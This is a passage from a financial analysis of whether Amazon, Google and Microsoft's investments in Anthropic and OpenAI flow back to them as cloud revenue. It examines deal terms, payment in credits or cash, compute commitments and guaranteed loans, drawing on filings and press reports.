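Less is known about Google's early investments. Anthropic's promise to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud suggests that the investments and the cloud contract were linked, but it is not evidence that Google paid in credits. Google's filings are little help because in 2026 they refer to "a private company" and do not name Anthropic, as Cape Fear Advisors found in *Adding it Up*. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic in ordinary equity, based on court documents.

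Anthropic's filing gives more detail on 2026. Under an agreement signed in March, Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares. Zinner writes that Google also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Nolan and Rijo both put this conditional funding at $30 billion. Google also has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the public offering price, which would reduce the remaining conditional funding by up to the same amount. Anthropic had drawn none of the conditional funding by the end of June 2026.

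To get the money, Anthropic must meet conditions under certain compute agreements with third parties. It must also reach targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months, which it says it has exceeded in the past. Google can delay the funding that depends on those targets.

The revenue condition doesn't fit well with the idea that Google is propping up its own customer. It lets Google withhold funding when weak sales leave the lab struggling to pay for computing, which is when a provider trying to prop up a customer would send money. The condition about compute agreements is closer to what critics describe, although it apparently covers more than Google's own cloud.

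### Payment in kind in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's registration for its public offering would be a natural place to find any exchange of shares or notes for computing from Amazon or Google. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its nonvoting Class N stock, but that doesn't show how they paid for the shares.

Published readings of the filing do describe one supplier, Broadcom, that finances Anthropic entirely in kind. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Rijo reports that, under a contract that took effect in March 2026, Broadcom will accept notes from Anthropic in place of up to $42 billion of this rent. The contract forbids Broadcom from paying any of that amount in cash. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter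 instead of paying.

This closely resembles the critics' picture of a supplier funding purchases of its own products without any money changing hands. But Broadcom is not one of the three cloud providers, and Anthropic must eventually pay for the equipment, with interest. Anthropic may not have used the arrangement yet. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026 with its partners' filings and found that Amazon held all of Anthropic's outstanding notes.

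The Broadcom contract states explicitly that the financing is not cash. No one has reported similar wording in the Amazon and Google agreements that Anthropic filed, so both companies probably paid cash for their 2026 shares. This is not certain, because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements.

### The evidence deal by deal

The investors no longer back only one lab each. Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, as Nolan notes. Amazon was one of the main investors in the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI announced in March 2026, along with Nvidia, SoftBank and Microsoft, according to *Leaked OpenAI financials show $38.5B loss and compute burn*. This makes any one investor's money harder to trace, because a lab can now spend Microsoft's cash at AWS or Amazon's cash at Azure.

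The table covers each provider's main investments in its original partner. The grades in the last column are for the evidence on how the provider paid, not the evidence that the deal took place.

| Deal | Instrument | Amount | Evidence on credits | Strength of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI, 2019 | Equity stake | $1 billion | Many credits, according to The Information; Altman said cash | Moderate: internal data, but a public statement conflicts with it |
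| Microsoft–OpenAI, 2021 | Equity stake | Up to $2 billion | None either way | None |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, 2023 | Equity stake | $10 billion | A significant portion in computing; credits paid for most training | Moderate: anonymous sources agree, but give no split |
| Amazon–Anthropic, 2023–2025 | Convertible notes | $8 billion | No reports of credits | Limited: filings give the amount but not the form of payment |
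| Amazon–Anthropic, 2026 | Preferred stock | $10 billion | No reports of credits | Fairly good: filed contracts, partly blacked out |
| Google–Anthropic, to January 2025 | Equity stake | Up to $2.55 billion | A linked cloud contract, but no reports of credits | Weak: mostly press reports |
| Google–Anthropic, 2026 | Preferred stock | About $10 billion | No reports of credits | Fairly good: filed contracts, partly blacked out |

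## How much of the cloud revenue could be the investors' own money

Suppose a lab receives $1 billion each from its cloud provider, other investors and customers, and then pays the provider $1 billion for computing. Because dollars are interchangeable, nobody can say whose money the lab used. An analyst can only set limits on how much of the payment came from the provider's investment.

The upper limit assumes that the lab spends as much of the provider's investment as it can on that provider's cloud, so the amount that comes back is the investment or the cloud bill, whichever is smaller. In the example, that is the full $1 billion. The lower limit assumes that the lab spends its customers' money on computing first, which in the example leaves nothing for investors to cover. If customers' money falls short, investors or lenders must make up the difference, but the cloud provider may not be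 one of them.

The lower limit favors the lab because it leaves out all costs other than computing, such as staff pay. A stricter test is to subtract those costs from customer revenue and see how much is left for computing.

### Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI

Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. By the end of that year, it had funded $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised since 2019. Even if OpenAI had spent none of that money before July 2025, it could have covered only 49% of the year's revenue. At least $12.2 billion came from elsewhere, or $11.1 billion counting the full $13 billion. Microsoft also took part in OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026. If its contribution came on top of the $13 billion, Microsoft's money could have covered more of the revenue.

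The true share was probably far below 49%, because OpenAI had been training models on Azure for years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, wrote that as of June 2025 Azure was booking all of OpenAI's cloud spending, which exceeded $10 billion. With bills of that size, OpenAI probably had little of Microsoft's money left by July 2025, and Microsoft added little after September.

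The $24.1 billion includes more than cloud fees. According to The Next Web, OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing and for the cost of building models, and also gives Microsoft a share of its revenue. Zitron's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* cites a report that puts this share at 20%, which would be about $2.6 billion of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. OpenAI owes this money only when its customers buy something, so this part of Microsoft's revenue depends on real sales.

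Much of the rest depends on other investors. According to Cape Fear Advisors, citing accounts that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. If the payments were about $17 billion, they exceeded OpenAI's entire revenue by nearly $4 billion. Investors must have covered at least that difference, even if all of OpenAI's revenue went to Microsoft. If OpenAI instead paid every bill with the same mix of customer and investor money, customers funded only about 38% of what Microsoft received. That percentage is rough because costs usually include items that use no cash, such as shares given to staff.

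The OpenAI figures therefore support doubts that demand will last more strongly than they support the claim of recycling. Much of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI would be at risk if investors stopped funding OpenAI, but most of that funding did not come from Microsoft.

Microsoft's total spending of over $100 billion on the partnership does not change the upper limit, because most of it never passed through OpenAI's bank account. The spending does affect whether the partnership is profitable, since Microsoft had to spend heavily on data centres to earn the $24.1 billion.

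Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI supplied around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, assuming that Microsoft's AI business had kept growing at the 123% rate the company reported in March 2026. That would put the business's revenue at about $34 billion for the year. Microsoft's entire investment in OpenAI could account for at most 35% of that, or half of OpenAI's share. OpenAI supplied about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue, so at most about 3.5% of the total could have been Microsoft's own money.

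### Anthropic up to the end of 2025

Anthropic's filings make a fuller comparison possible, though the figures for 2024 and 2025 are partly estimates.

| $ billion | Compute cost | Revenue | Money from Amazon and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.4 | Under 0.1 | Up to 6.6 |
| 2024 | About 1.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 2025 | About 7 | About 5 | 1.0 |
| First half of 2026 | 8.9 | 16.3 | About 20 |
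| Third quarter of 2026 | 9.9 | 17.0 | No new sum reported |

The 2023 compute cost comes from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The 2024 and 2025 costs assume that it grew fourfold each year. The 2024 revenue is an estimate by The Information, and the 2025 revenue is based on a report that revenue grew twelvefold that year. For investments up to 2025, the last column uses the announcement date, because Amazon and Google paid in instalments. It leaves out the conditional funding they agreed to in 2026.

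Anthropic's computing cost about $9 billion from 2023 to 2025. Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to $11.6 billion in the company over the same period, which could have covered the entire cost.

Amazon's investment alone could also have covered Anthropic's AWS bill for 2024 and 2025. Zitron's anonymous sources put that bill at $1.36 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025, a total of about $4 billion, which almost exactly matches Amazon's initial investment. If Anthropic kept spending at September's rate of $519 million a month, its bill for the two years was about $5.6 billion, well below the $8 billion Amazon had invested by then. Zitron says the reported sums are what Anthropic paid in cash after any discounts or credits, so credits cannot explain this part of Amazon's revenue.

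Google's share of the bill is less certain, because Zitron had no figures for it. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025, which works out to roughly $2.3 billion. AWS received $1.44 billion of that, or about 60%, and much of the rest probably went to Google, Anthropic's other main cloud provider at the time. Zitron guesses that the Google bill for 2024 was about as large as the AWS bill. If so, the table understates that year's cost by about $1 billion, but Amazon's and Google's money could still have covered the costs for all three years.

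Customers paid Anthropic about $5.5 billion over this period, so even under the lower limit investors covered roughly $3.5 billion of the computing. Anthropic looks more dependent under the stricter test. Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. The remaining $8 billion was larger than the estimated compute bill, so if customers paid for everything else, investors paid for all of Anthropic's computing that year.

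Those investors were not necessarily Amazon and Google. In 2025 Anthropic also raised $16.5 billion in two rounds of venture funding, more than enough to cover its loss. The critics' strongest evidence in Anthropic's accounts is probably from 2024, when it raised less from other investors. The Information reported that Anthropic used up $5.6 billion of cash that year, while the funding rounds that Zitron lists from other investors come to about $2.1 billion. Unless Anthropic began the year with large reserves, it must have spent a good deal of Amazon and Google's money. More than half of the $5.6 billion went on a one-off payment for access to data centres.

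### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's customers began to pay for much more of its computing in 2026. In the first half of the year, it had revenue of $16.286 billion and compute costs of $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue was about 1.8 times compute costs, so the lower limit on how much of the cloud revenue came from investors falls to zero.

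The upper limit stays at 100%, however, because Amazon and Google bought about $20 billion of shares in those six months. That money would have covered Anthropic's computing for the first nine months of 2026, which cost $18.8 billion. With limits of zero and 100%, the calculation gives no useful answer for this period.

Anthropic's bank balance is more helpful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. It has therefore spent only about $10 billion more than its customers have paid it, which is less than Amazon and Google had agreed to invest by the end of 2025. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was a positive $3.9 billion, so it could have paid that period's cloud bills without the $20 billion. Most of what it raised in 2026 is still in the bank.

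Anthropic's finances were tighter in the third quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts revenue at $16.956 billion and compute costs at $9.863 billion. Compute costs were 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts total operating expenses at $17.5 billion. Under the stricter test, customers covered all the other costs and about 94% of compute costs, leaving a gap of $567 million. The other costs included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without these charges, customers would have covered all costs.

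About half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill may have gone to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which was not part of the original argument. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. In the same quarter, SpaceX received $5.028 billion from its largest customer. SpaceX did not name the customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic. If the two sums are the same money, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and all other suppliers shared the remaining $4.9 billion.

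Amazon may still depend on Anthropic much as Microsoft depends on OpenAI. *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie*, from Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, estimates that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $12 billion a year on AWS, out of Amazon's $15 billion in annual AI revenue.

The investors also supply some of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all use its models. In 2025, Zitron named Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, as Anthropic's second-largest customer. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's cloud, AWS, and gives Amazon a share of those sales. When a bank buys Claude through AWS, the money passes through an investor but comes from an independent customer. Purchases for an investor's own staff are harder to classify. They may reflect a real need for the product,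 but the money comes from the investor, so counting all revenue as outside money overstates how independent Anthropic is.

### Commitments much larger than the investments

Anthropic's contracts with all three cloud providers require it to pay minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computing. The last column of the table below assumes that Anthropic spends every invested dollar, including conditional money it has yet to receive, on meeting these minimums.

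| $ billion | Invested or committed | Further conditional money | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Most the investor could fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18 | 15 | 110.0, by April 2036 | 30% |
| Google | Up to 13.6 | 20 | 114.5, by July 2033 | 29% |
| Microsoft | 5 | None reported | 44.9, by May 2033 | 11% |

Some reporters put Google's conditional money at $30 billion, which would raise Google's percentage to 38%. All these percentages are probably too high, because Anthropic had already spent some of the early investments. The $114.5 billion is well below the $200 billion commitment to Google that the press reported earlier in 2026. Zinner could not determine whether both figures cover the same contracts. If the larger figure is right, Google's investments could fund an even smaller part of what Anthropic owes it.

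At least 60% of the minimum payments to each provider must therefore come from someone other than that provider. It is uncertain whether customers will supply that money. Anthropic's amended S-1 lists about $895.4 billion of commitments of all kinds, although $213.8 billion of this is conditional or under cancellable contracts. The company expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue over a year would be $67.8 billion, so without further growth, revenue would not cover these payments even if Anthropic had no other costs.

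Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments than it has. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But if its growth stalled, it would draw on these reserves to pay for computing, and some of the cash came from Amazon and Google. Their 2026 investments could then return to them as cloud revenue after all, a year or more after they made them.

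### Loans that suppliers guarantee

Suppliers can also help a lab buy computing power without giving it any money. According to Epoch AI, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, will cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

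A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Lenders have provided about $15.2 billion for five data centres, which a company called Fluidstack will rent and sublet to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay.

The upper limits exclude this money because outside institutions supply it. It would become recycled investment only if Anthropic or Fluidstack defaulted and the guarantors had to pay. The guarantees weaken the evidence of independent demand, since some lenders might have refused without them. But other lenders provided $4.5 billion for the chips with no guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of that difference, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

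### Gains on the investors' stakes

The gains on the investors' stakes also inflate Anthropic's net loss, the usual measure of how much support it needs. When Anthropic's valuation rises, so does the value of the convertible notes that Amazon holds. Anthropic has to record that increase as a loss because the notes are a debt it owes. This was the main reason for its net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, when its operating loss was $567 million. Using the net loss as the amount investors had to cover would overstate that amount about fortyfold.
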